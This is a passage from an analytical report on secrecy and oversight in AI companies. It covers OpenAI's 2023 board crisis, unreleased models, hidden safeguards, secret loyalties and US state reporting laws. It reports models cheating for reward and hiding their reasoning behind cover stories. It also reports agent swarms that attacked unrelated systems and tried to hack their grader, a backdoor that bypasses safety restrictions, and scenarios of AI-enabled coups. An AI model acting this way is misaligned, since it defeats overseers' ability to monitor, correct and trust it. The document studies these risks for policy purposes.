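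The first two allegations are the best supported, because directors can say from their own experience that nobody told them something. But an omission does not prove an intention to deceive. OpenAI's executives may not have expected ChatGPT to attract much attention, and they were evidently not hiding the technology itself, since they had shown the directors the more powerful GPT-4 that summer. Toner drew a harsher conclusion, that Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role". The failure to disclose the startup fund is harder to explain as a mistake, since a director's independence depends on disclosing that kind of interest.

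The allegations of false statements are more serious and depend on fewer people's accounts. For example, several witnesses mentioned the allegation about GPT-4 Turbo, but they did not all learn of it separately. McCauley said the directors had seen screenshots, which came from Murati. The witnesses' agreement therefore adds little to Murati's account and the documents she kept.

### The 52-page memo

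Much of this material reached the directors through Sutskever. Toner testified that the process that led to the dismissal began when he contacted her with serious concerns. The independent directors then asked him for supporting screenshots, and he sent them a 52-page memo. On its first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", and of undermining his executives and turning them against each other. In a deposition on 1 October 2025 and again at the trial, Sutskever confirmed under oath that he had written the memo. He had thought dismissal was the right response and had been considering it for at least a year.

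The deposition also showed that little of the memo came from Sutskever's own observation. He said that most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. In the GPT-4 Turbo episode, he had not spoken to Jason Kwon, the executive whose opinion Altman had supposedly misreported, and did not know whether the model had gone through safety review. OpenAI's Brad Lightcap had told Murati a claim about why Altman left his earlier job at Y Combinator, and Murati repeated it to Sutskever, who did not check it with Lightcap. Asked why he had not spoken to several people the memo named, Sutskever said that it had not occurred to him.

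Part of the memo came from Sutskever's own experience. He said that Altman had told him and another senior researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run. Sutskever regarded this as lying, though managers who avoid disappointing people can contradict themselves in the same way without planning to.

Sutskever did not withdraw his accusations. When asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view, he said no, but that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He called second-hand knowledge an invitation to investigate further. The memo had suggested people for the board to interview, but he did not know whether anyone had followed up.

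His evidence is somewhat more credible because testimony that damaged OpenAI's chief executive could have cost him money. Messages among executives suggest that he held about $4 billion in vested OpenAI shares in November 2023, and he still had a stake when he testified. He also believed that OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. By the time he testified, however, he had founded his own AI company.

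### Murati's evidence

Murati worked with Altman every day, so her testimony is the most direct. She was concerned that he told one person one thing and the next "completely the opposite" (Bensinger and Babu, 2026). She testified that he was sometimes deceptive with her and others. Peters (2026) reports in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* that, according to Murati, Altman had told her something false about the legal department's position on safety review for GPT-4 Turbo.

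She had criticised Altman long before his dismissal. In a document dated 30 September 2022, apparently shared with him, she complained of "constant panic" about projects and people, and asked him to bring his concerns to her directly so that she did not hear them from others. She also described pressure to reach $100 million in revenue by whatever route. She wrote this 14 months before the crisis and could not have shaped it to suit the later dispute, so it is better evidence of what she thought than anything she said afterwards.

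How Murati took those concerns to the board is less clear. She denied a report that she had complained to the directors about Altman's management (Fortune, 2024). Toner, however, testified that conversations with Murati had been a significant factor in the board's decision to dismiss Altman, and that afterwards Murati seemed uninterested in telling her own team this. In Toner's view, Murati was watching which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". If Toner is right, the staff who followed Murati in demanding Altman's return did not know that she had helped persuade the board to remove him.

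### Altman's answer and the verdict

Altman denied the accusations when he testified on 12 May 2026. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he said (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Musk's lawyer Steven Molo told him that Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley had all sworn that Altman had lied to or misled them. Altman answered that he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree (The Mendocino Voice). McCauley had testified that other people at OpenAI were copying dishonest behaviour. Altman also denied having fostered a "toxic culture of lying" (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

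Everyone in this dispute had a reason to give a slanted account. Altman risked losing his position, Toner and McCauley had lost theirs, and Murati and Sutskever now run AI companies that could gain if OpenAI does badly. But Murati and Sutskever each said that Altman had made conflicting statements to them personally, and the directors separately said they had been left uninformed. This is considerable evidence that senior colleagues found him unreliable, but weaker evidence about his intentions, which the witnesses could only infer.

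The court did not decide whether Altman had misled the board. On 18 May, the nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had missed the legal deadline for suing, according to the Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed Musk's claims. She had said before the trial that the case would depend partly on whether the jury believed the witnesses, but because Musk had sued too late, the jurors never had to decide that.

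Schizer testified that a board could not accept a chief executive who released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it needed none, even if the model turned out to be safe. But Molo had asked him to assume those facts, so his answer concerns what a board should do if they are true and does not establish that they are.

### Did anyone cite the stakes?

Altman believed the stakes were enormous. In February 2023 Musk wrote to him that "the fate of civilization is at stake", and he replied that he agreed. He also told Musk that OpenAI had made sure neither Google nor anyone else was on a path to sole control of AGI, which is close to the reasoning in the founders' early emails. This exchange came less than three months after the launch of ChatGPT, which the directors say they discovered on Twitter.

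In the reported testimony, however, neither Altman nor anyone else argued that the board had to stay uninformed because AI was dangerous. Altman's defence was that the accusations were wrong. His accusers suggested more ordinary explanations for his conduct, such as resistance to oversight, dislike of conflict and commercial haste. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, Musk's lawyers pointed to OpenAI's dealings with companies in which Altman had a stake, including the fusion firm Helion. Altman said in his deposition that an OpenAI conflicts committee tracked such interests.

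The argument from stakes would have fit poorly anyway. A launch date, the ownership of an investment fund and one director's opinion of another are not information hazards, because the directors could not have used them to build a dangerous model. In the decision rule, d would have been close to zero, while c included the chance that a board unaware of one skipped safety review would fail to prevent another.

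Murati's evidence also suggests that safety was not the issue. She stood by her criticisms of Altman but testified that her concerns were "completely management related". She was asking him to lead clearly and not undermine her in a very hard job. Her testimony agrees with the published summary of the law firm's findings, but it describes her concerns rather than the board's. Her description is also slightly misleading on its own, because an executive who misstates whether a model needs a safety review creates a safety problem, whatever his reason.

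McCauley saw rising stakes as a reason for more candour. She testified that the board doubted whether it was really overseeing the for-profit company at a time when "the stakes were going to get a lot higher". Other evidence suggests that directors also thought about who should control AGI. During the crisis, Murati texted Altman that the directors did not care if everyone quit and just did not want his "hand on agi". Sutskever recalled executives warning that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman came back, and Toner answering that its destruction could be consistent with the mission. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he was sure OpenAI was not in them.

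These remarks are about whether to remove Altman, and they reached the public through other people's messages and memories. They do not show that the directors withheld their reasons because of the stakes. The record also has large gaps: the court released only parts of the depositions, the law firm's report remains private, and the lawyers had little reason to ask what anyone believed about dangerous information in a lawsuit about a charity's purpose. Somebody may have used the stakes to justify secrecy in a conversation that no witness described. On the available evidence, though, this was a dispute about power and trust inside an organisation that believed the stakes were high, not a case of secrecy justified by those stakes.

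### The board's own secrecy

The directors who accused Altman of concealment had also kept a good deal from him. Sutskever sent his memo only to the three independent directors, in a disappearing email. He said he had a general concern about leaks. He kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman "would just find a way to make" the discussions about him "disappear". He wrote a similar memo criticising Brockman.

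The case for keeping the inquiry secret is strong. People who report on their boss need protection, and a chief executive who learns of an investigation can pressure witnesses or change who judges the case. The directors thought Altman had attempted something like this twice. The first occasion they had in mind was the dispute over Toner's paper. The other was in April 2023, when, Toner testified, Altman proposed removing D'Angelo because of a conflict of interest. D'Angelo's company sold access to other firms' AI models, but by Toner's account the board had already agreed that only someone closely involved in training competing models would have to leave. She suspected that Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse to remove a director who had become more active. If she was right, the directors could have lost their four-to-two majority by warning Altman.

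A rule allowing directors to investigate a chief executive without telling him would also pass Kant's publicity test, since a company could announce it in advance. But the rule does not require disappearing messages. An accusation that might end someone's career should leave a permanent record for the accused and for anyone who later reviews the decision. Lawyers kept copies of the memo, so the public eventually learned what it said.

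Secrecy clearly caused problems even before the dismissal. It left the memo's claims largely untested, because the person best placed to rebut them did not know they existed and, as far as Sutskever knew, nobody interviewed the other people involved. The directors also misjudged the staff. Sutskever had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way". A few discreet conversations with senior managers might have corrected that, though each would have increased the risk of a leak. In hindsight, Sutskever thought the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced.

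The main reason for secrecy ended with Altman's removal, since he then knew that the board had acted against him and could no longer obstruct the inquiry from inside. The directors still had some reasons for discretion. Naming Murati or Sutskever would have exposed people who had spoken in confidence, and publishing unproven accusations could have been unfair to Altman and led to a lawsuit. But these reasons applied to sources and details. The directors could have disclosed, from their own knowledge, that they had learned of ChatGPT's launch on social media and had not known who owned the startup fund, as Toner did on a podcast six months later.

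People speculated about what the board had left unexplained. On the day of the announcement, Fortune (2023) relayed theories about how much money OpenAI was losing, a separate investment fund that Altman was raising, and a split between supporters of profit and of the nonprofit. Others guessed that a technical breakthrough had frightened the board, which Toner later denied. McCauley said the directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". She knew of the calls only from others, but if they happened, employees were hearing a vivid story from Altman and Brockman when the board had given them only a single vague sentence.

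The silence also lost the directors the ally they most needed. Murati testified that the board's process was neither trustworthy nor transparent, and that she had pressed for a fuller explanation. According to Toner, Murati had been willing to serve as interim chief executive only if the board could "legitimize" its decision. Both accounts are hard to reconcile with Murati's own messages. At about 2:30 on the Monday morning, she told Altman that the directors had walked her through "all the reasons". They may have done so only after she had made up her mind, or the reasons may not have persuaded her.

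Sutskever testified that over the same weekend the directors also privately considered a proposal to merge with Anthropic, whose leaders would have run the combined company. He did not know which side had suggested it. There was a call with Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, but Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks ended almost at once. Companies normally keep merger talks confidential, but this plan would have put AGI into what some directors may have considered safer hands, and the employees who would have had to carry it out were threatening to leave.

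A fuller explanation might not have saved the board. Employees had a lot of money at stake. Lightcap estimated that weekend that buying out their shares would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's. People tend to judge kindly those who make them rich, and Microsoft had offered the staff jobs. The board might have done better to suspend Altman, announce an outside inquiry and give him a chance to answer. That would have protected the witnesses without asking 770 people to accept a final decision on trust. Nobody can know whether the staff would have waited for the result.

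In a podcast interview quoted by California Insider, Altman said that the board had the legal power to fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work", and called this a governance failure. Under questioning from OpenAI's lawyer at the trial, he added that the old board had technically fired him, rehired him and appointed its successors. The directors' formal powers were therefore never in doubt, but they lacked the support of people who could have judged their case, most of whom had not heard it.

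## Unreleased models and hidden model behaviour

OpenAI's directors saw GPT-4 months before the public did. By late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models that alarmed many of their own staff, and the debate had shifted from who should know about a powerful model to who should have one.

A developer can have an excellent reason not to release a model. If the model can break into well-defended computers, giving it to everybody means giving it to criminals. But this reason justifies only the decision not to release it. Keeping the model, using it and hiding what it can do each need a separate justification.

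| Decision | What would justify it | Who gains power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not to release the model | The public, including criminals, would do more harm than good with it | Nobody, if the model stays unused |
| To keep it instead of deleting it | The developer can guard it against thieves | Whoever controls access, if they later use it |
| To use it inside the company | The developer can control the model and will use it well | The staff and executives with access |
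| To hide what it can do | Outsiders who knew would make a catastrophe more likely | The same people, and outsiders cannot object |

Even a reckless company would be right to withhold a tool for mass break-ins, so the first decision hardly depends on the premise that the company is a responsible actor. The last two depend on it heavily because they leave a few people with a power that others cannot check.

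### What staff at Anthropic and OpenAI fear

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. In internal tests, the models had become difficult and perhaps impossible to contain or control. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

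Two technical problems contribute to the fear. Developers train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models are better at getting the reward by cheating. Developers have relied on a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or produced a cover story. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

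Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. Some people see this as a solution, because the companies could still sell products for business, science and mathematics. But employees told Mills that they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and an internal-only policy would leave those executives in charge of the models.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson addressed internal use directly, saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson said that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of its models, and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. In the replies Mills quotes, neither company denied having such models or described how they had behaved in tests.

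The sources are anonymous, and Mills does not say what share of employees agree with them. But their fears are consistent with what senior people have said openly. Anthropic's alignment lead warned in September that development was becoming too fast to keep safe, and Altman praised the industry-wide limits proposed by OpenAI's chief scientist.

AI companies barely hide the existence of their unreleased models. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other mathematical problems. Companies have good reason to advertise results like these, but less reason to publicise a model's failures in containment tests, which the public learned about partly from anonymous staff.

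### What Amodei announced

Six days after Mills's report, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called for legislation to slow AI development and described what Anthropic had already done. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports three main steps:

- Anthropic delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve their alignment and the security of their weights.
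- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better misuse classifiers, the software that detects dangerous requests.
- It will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model in research to improve future ones. Amodei called this an experiment and said the wait might grow longer.

The pause on releases keeps finished models from the public. The training delay applies to models Anthropic has not yet trained. The 14-day wait is the most directly relevant to private power, because it limits what the company may do with a model that only it has.

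Amodei disclosed the delay, its minimum length and the reasons for it, and said no safety or security incident had prompted it. Neither Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) nor ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports a measurable standard for ending the delay or describes what the withheld models can do. Anthropic will judge its own progress and extend the delay if it is not satisfied.

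Outsiders also cannot easily tell how much the delay changed. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a reader asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one generation and moved on to the next stage, as it would have anyway. Another answered that someone would blow the whistle on a fake pause. That is plausible only if enough staff know what the company's computers are doing. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have roughly the same access as employees and would be better placed to check.

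An action that sets a company back is better evidence of care than a statement, but the size of the setback here is hard to measure. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research continues. He thought his model slightly underestimated the effect. He expected a longer delay from the 14-day wait if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress: about two weeks for AI that can fully automate AI research, and about four weeks for AI that can do nearly all office work.

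Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff, including several of its most senior capabilities leads, to alignment, security and safeguards. A company that wanted only good publicity would be less likely to do this. Its share price rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although many other things can move a newly listed stock.

Amodei considers a complete halt "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build AI first and because he believes it can be built safely. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post made a numerical version of this argument, in which stopping unilaterally is a bad bet if rapid development has an 80% chance of going well if you do it and a 60% chance if anyone else does. The arithmetic is right, but the 20-point difference is the responsible-actor premise expressed as a number. A company that accepted this premise could use the same difference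 to justify keeping its best model private or hiding it from a government.

Amodei's own strategy gives him a reason not to go that far. He wants other companies to copy Anthropic's safety methods and practices, and the public to have detailed analyses of the risks. Neither can happen if Anthropic keeps those methods and analyses secret. He also acknowledged a tension in the strategy, since leading gives Anthropic more influence but also speeds up the whole field.

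### What can go wrong behind closed doors

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, examined internal deployment before the events of 2026. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expected companies to do this more often, because AI that can do the work of AI researchers is most valuable to an AI company. The leading company could use its model to extend its lead, and might release less to the public so that competitors learned less.

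They warned of two dangers. The first is that a company might unknowingly assign research to a "scheming" model, one that covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Such a model could acquire access and computing resources through its ordinary work, and outsiders would have no chance to notice.

The second danger is that a sharp speed-up in AI research inside one company could give the people in charge economic and political power before anyone else realises what has happened. This could happen even if the model never misbehaves. Elections, courts and newspapers can restrain power only if people know who has it. Stix and colleagues feared that such a hidden gain in power could disrupt democratic institutions, either gradually or abruptly.

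In 2025 this was mostly a forecast. Stix and colleagues acknowledged that little was known about how companies used their internal models, and that no public evidence showed whether they used them with minimal scrutiny. There is more evidence now. According to ABC News, the nonprofit METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff at the company's invitation. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the change to help from AI. At that rate, six months without a release would hide roughly as much progress as a year would have hidden before.

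Unreleased models have also caused trouble outside the companies that made them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. One target was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet's infrastructure. Mills confirms that the models responsible were unreleased.

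Anthropic had milder incidents. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended outside cybersecurity tests of pre-release models after three incidents it had disclosed in July. The company also briefly stopped its own tests of such models and paused some training. These cases support its spokesperson's remark to Mills. A company that withholds a model from the public may still be unable to confine the model's actions to its own systems.

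### The case for holding back

Despite these risks, withholding a dangerous model can be much safer than releasing it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one user in a million would try to cause a disaster with the model and that each attempt has a 1% chance of success. With 100 million users, there would be about 100 attempts and a 63% chance that at least one succeeded. Suppose instead that the company keeps the model, with a 5% chance that its leaders would abuse their sole control of it and a 50% chance that they would succeed if they did. The risk from them would be 2.5%, so withholding the model can be safer even on a rather pessimistic view of executives.

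Withholding a model also gives developers time to build safeguards. Anthropic revealed its model Mythos in April 2026 but kept it from the public, partly because it was extremely good at getting past cybersecurity defences. In June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, after concluding that its safeguards had improved. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes both decisions. The public knew that Anthropic was withholding a model and broadly why, and waited about two months for a comparable one.

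However, the comparison above is only with releasing the model to everybody. Leaving the model unused would also remove the 2.5%, apart from the risk of theft, and sharing access with other institutions might reduce it. The numbers also don't measure the size of the harm. Criminals with a widely available model face defenders who have it too, but there may be nobody able to resist a company that abuses a uniquely powerful model.

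A developer may answer that its safety researchers need to study the model to learn how to control it. That is a good reason to let them use it, but not to build a stronger model with it before they have finished. Anthropic's 14-day wait is based on this distinction. Amodei proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland thought was too short.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, proposed almost the reverse of an internal-only policy. The lab with the best model would promise not to use it for frontier AI research, and everyone else would have access to it. Howard argued that the frontier would then stop advancing. The plan would fail if a competitor used the model to overtake the leader, and it would not stop criminals from misusing the model. But it would prevent a company that judges a model too dangerous for others from using it to extend its own lead.

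### Safeguards that users cannot see

Howard was reacting to a safeguard in Fable 5. When a user asked for help with certain kinds of advanced AI development, the system passed the request to a less capable model without notifying the user. Anthropic had disclosed this practice in a 319-page safety document published with the release. After about a day of criticism, a company spokesperson apologised, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff," and the company said it would make every such switch visible.

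Anthropic said it imposed the restriction because its terms prohibited customers from using the model to create competing AI systems, and because it did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to improve their chips and software. Neither is a reason for hiding the switch from the person affected. Hiding it might have made the filter harder to evade, but it also meant that researchers could mistake a weaker model's answer for the best that Fable 5 could do.

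The case falls between a published safeguard and one that nobody outside the company knows about. Both kinds of safeguard differ from a secret loyalty, which is a model's hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group.

| Kind of behaviour | What outsiders know | Whom it serves | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published safeguard | That it exists and what it is for | Users and the public, if it works as described | A model tells the user that it will not help with a cyberattack |
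| Undisclosed safeguard | Nothing, or only what a careful reader finds | Possibly the public, but outsiders cannot check | A filter silently weakens answers on a dangerous subject |
| Secret loyalty | Nothing, and they believe the model serves its users | One person or group | A model gives officials advice that quietly favours its maker's chief executive |

A safeguard can be badly chosen or self-serving without being a secret loyalty. For instance, Fable 5's restriction protected Anthropic from competition, but the company had described it in writing and stopped hiding it when people objected.

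### Who could order a secret loyalty

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish secret loyalties from basic backdoors. A basic backdoor makes a model misbehave when it meets a particular trigger. A model with a sophisticated secret loyalty would need no trigger and would work towards someone's goals in many situations, deciding for itself when to act. Backdoors are already feasible. In 2025 a security researcher working alone put a backdoor into the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 that let users bypass its safety restrictions.

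Banerjee and Aarne thought current models lacked the intelligence, independence and awareness of their situation to scheme for somebody else, but might soon develop them. If Mills's sources are right that the newest internal models hide their reasoning and invent cover stories, those models may already be developing these abilities, since a model that can deceive its testers on its own initiative could probably also deceive them for someone else.

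The paper lists four kinds of attacker: hostile states, insiders, misaligned AI agents and terrorist organisations. An insider could be an employee whom a foreign government has bribed, or the person in charge. The paper's definition of integrity allows for the second case because it requires a model to be free of "secret or unauthorized modifications", and a change that a chief executive orders privately is secret even if it is in one sense authorised.

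In "AI-Enabled Coups" (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that such a person might use secretly loyal AI systems to seize power. People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse, but AI systems that replaced them and were loyal to one leader would not. They also warn that a few senior people could get exclusive access to the most powerful AI, which an internal-only policy would give them. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group for which Lifland writes, has published a scenario in which the head of an AI company quietly takes power. The scenario shows how the steps might fit together, but not how likely they are.

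Ordinary security would stop a rogue employee more easily than a chief executive. Banerjee and Aarne recommend strict access controls, tamper-proof records, programmes to detect insider threats, and audits of training data and finished models. They consider all their proposed defences underdeveloped. Even well-developed defences would be of limited use if the staff running them reported to whoever had ordered the change to the model.

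### Hidden behaviour as insurance

An executive who wanted power would have an obvious motive for a secret loyalty. Someone who sincerely feared a catastrophe could reach the same decision by extending the argument for secrecy:

1. Somebody careless or malicious might steal the model, seize it or misuse it.
2. A hidden disposition could make the model resist them or stay loyal to the careful people who built it.
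3. If others knew about the disposition, they would remove it.
4. So the builders should install it and tell nobody.

The idea that anyone would create a secret loyalty to serve a safety mission should be treated as a hypothesis unless someone documents a case. The Pentagon's fear that Claude might contain hidden biases or backdoors is not a documented case.

The argument is most persuasive about theft. A thief has no right to a working model and could use an explanation of its protection to defeat it. Seizure is a harder case, because the builders have to decide in advance which transfers of control are illegitimate. A government might take over a lab under a law its legislature had passed, or a board might dismiss a founder for misleading it. If the founder had made the model loyal to himself because he thought he was the safest person to control it, the model would respond to his lawful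 removal as it would to a theft. During OpenAI's leadership dispute in November 2023, such a model would have acted for whoever at the company had ordered that loyalty built in.

Hiding a behaviour is also more serious than hiding a fact. A withheld document does nothing while it is secret, and the company can publish it after discovering a mistake. A model with a hidden loyalty affects people who have not agreed to it, including customers who think the model is working for them. It may continue to do so after its builders have changed their minds or lost access to it. Developers also cannot yet reliably give a model the goals they intend, so a disposition meant only for emergencies might appear at other times. Unless someone told the company's safety testers about the disposition, they would be unable to distinguish it from a dangerous fault and would be certifying a model they did not understand.

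Rivals with equally good reason to trust themselves could claim the same licence. Governments and hospitals would then be using AI systems from several makers, each of which had secretly decided whom its system should ultimately obey. Once one of these hidden loyalties was discovered, people would also have reason to doubt honest developers' assurances about their models.

A developer worried about theft would do better to announce that its models contain protections against unauthorised use, state whom they are meant to stop, and keep only the technical details secret. Independent inspectors could examine those details and confirm that the protections do not favour the company's leaders over its board or the law. Thieves would learn that the models were protected, but they would probably have assumed that anyway. An announced policy could also meet Kant's publicity test, which a secret loyalty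 would fail.

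## Checks on secrets that may have to be kept

An inspector can examine the details of a hidden safeguard without making them public. Several other arrangements also let someone besides the secret's keeper judge whether secrecy is justified.

| Arrangement | Who learns what | Who can act on it | Where it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published rule | Everyone learns what kinds of information the company withholds, and why | Staff, customers and legislators | The company decides what falls under the rule |
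| Review date or delayed release | Everyone learns the content, but late | Critics, courts and voters, after the event | A warning may arrive after the harm |
| Confidential report to government | A few officials read the company's own account | A regulator, within its legal powers | Officials may be unable to check the account |
| Outside audit | The auditor sees internal records and the public sees a summary | The company, and any regulator that reads the audit | The company may choose the auditor |
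| Independent investigation | Investigators see the raw records of one event | The company, regulators and readers of the findings | The company may set the questions and remove passages |
| Protected channel for staff | Directors or officials learn what an employee has seen | The same directors or officials | Staff may be afraid, or know too little |

### Published rules and expiry dates

MIRI published its rule but not its results in 2018. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, likewise publishes its rules for protecting companies' secrets but not the secrets. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers working on an unreleased model know about it, and they refer to it by a codename such as "playful-panda". Staff should avoid even saying that they lack access to a model, because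 such denials would help people work out which models METR can access. Outsiders can judge whether these rules are sensible without learning the secrets, but they cannot see whether METR follows the rules.

An expiry date takes part of the decision away from whoever keeps the secret, because the secrecy ends unless someone makes a case for extending it. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in software, publishes a flaw if the maker has not fixed it within 90 days. The US government automatically declassifies most historically valuable records after 25 years unless officials justify an exemption. Under MIRI's nondisclosed-by-default policy, by contrast, research stayed secret unless someone made a case for releasing it.

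AI methods go out of date quickly, so a lab could probably keep documents sealed for months rather than decades. It should set the release date when the secrecy begins and need an outsider's approval to extend it. It could also publish a cryptographic hash of the sealed document, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed a word before release. These measures don't help with urgent warnings.

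### What the state laws require

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require large AI developers to report to officials in confidence. The California law (AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) and the New York law (the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*) both apply to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and place heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Illinois based much of its SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, on these two laws but added a requirement for an annual independent audit.

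| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Confidential summaries on internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Every three months, or on another schedule that the state accepts | Regular |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
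| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Protection for staff who report | For certain safety staff | None in the act itself | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

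The start dates for Illinois come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and the reporting duties from Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). New York has already opened registration for the developers its law covers.

All three laws cover models that the public cannot use, because they require large developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. California and New York define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

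The public learns much less about internal models. California and New York require a developer to publish a transparency report when it makes a new frontier model available to others, so a model that stays inside the company doesn't require one. If companies adopted the internal-only policy that some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI are debating, the public would get no such report on the most powerful models. Officials would still receive confidential summaries, which both states exempt from public records requests.

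Companies also decide for themselves what is too sensitive to publish. Both laws let a developer redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must keep the full text for five years, and must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. This keeps the secret shallow, because readers know that something has been withheld. But neither law requires an official to approve the redaction, or the company to publish the full text after the five years.

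Lying is riskier for a company than staying silent. Both states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

Both states define a critical safety incident narrowly. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service stole a company's best model, the company would therefore not have to report the theft as an incident until somebody was hurt. A model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

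Enforcement may be weak too. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face one. The laws may not survive in their present form. Pozza, Scott and White point out that New York's is in tension with the Trump administration's efforts to replace differing state laws with a federal one.

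The White House has so far relied on voluntary commitments, made with AI companies on 29 September 2026 in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies may have to choose their auditors before the standards are settled.

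### Auditors and invited reviewers

An auditor can check claims that a regulator would otherwise have to take on trust. In Illinois, an auditor will check whether a developer has complied with its own safety framework. According to Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, the auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and a summary and a redacted report must be public within 30 days. The audit will be less useful if the framework is weak, because the developer can then comply by doing very little.

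Some companies already let outsiders see what they withhold from the public. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage, and METR (2026) discussed the redactions in its own review. Readers of such a review do not see the redacted passages, but they can learn the opinion of an outsider who has seen them.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than earlier outside evaluators had received. They could approve which non-public evidence the report included but had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

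### An investigation on OpenAI's premises

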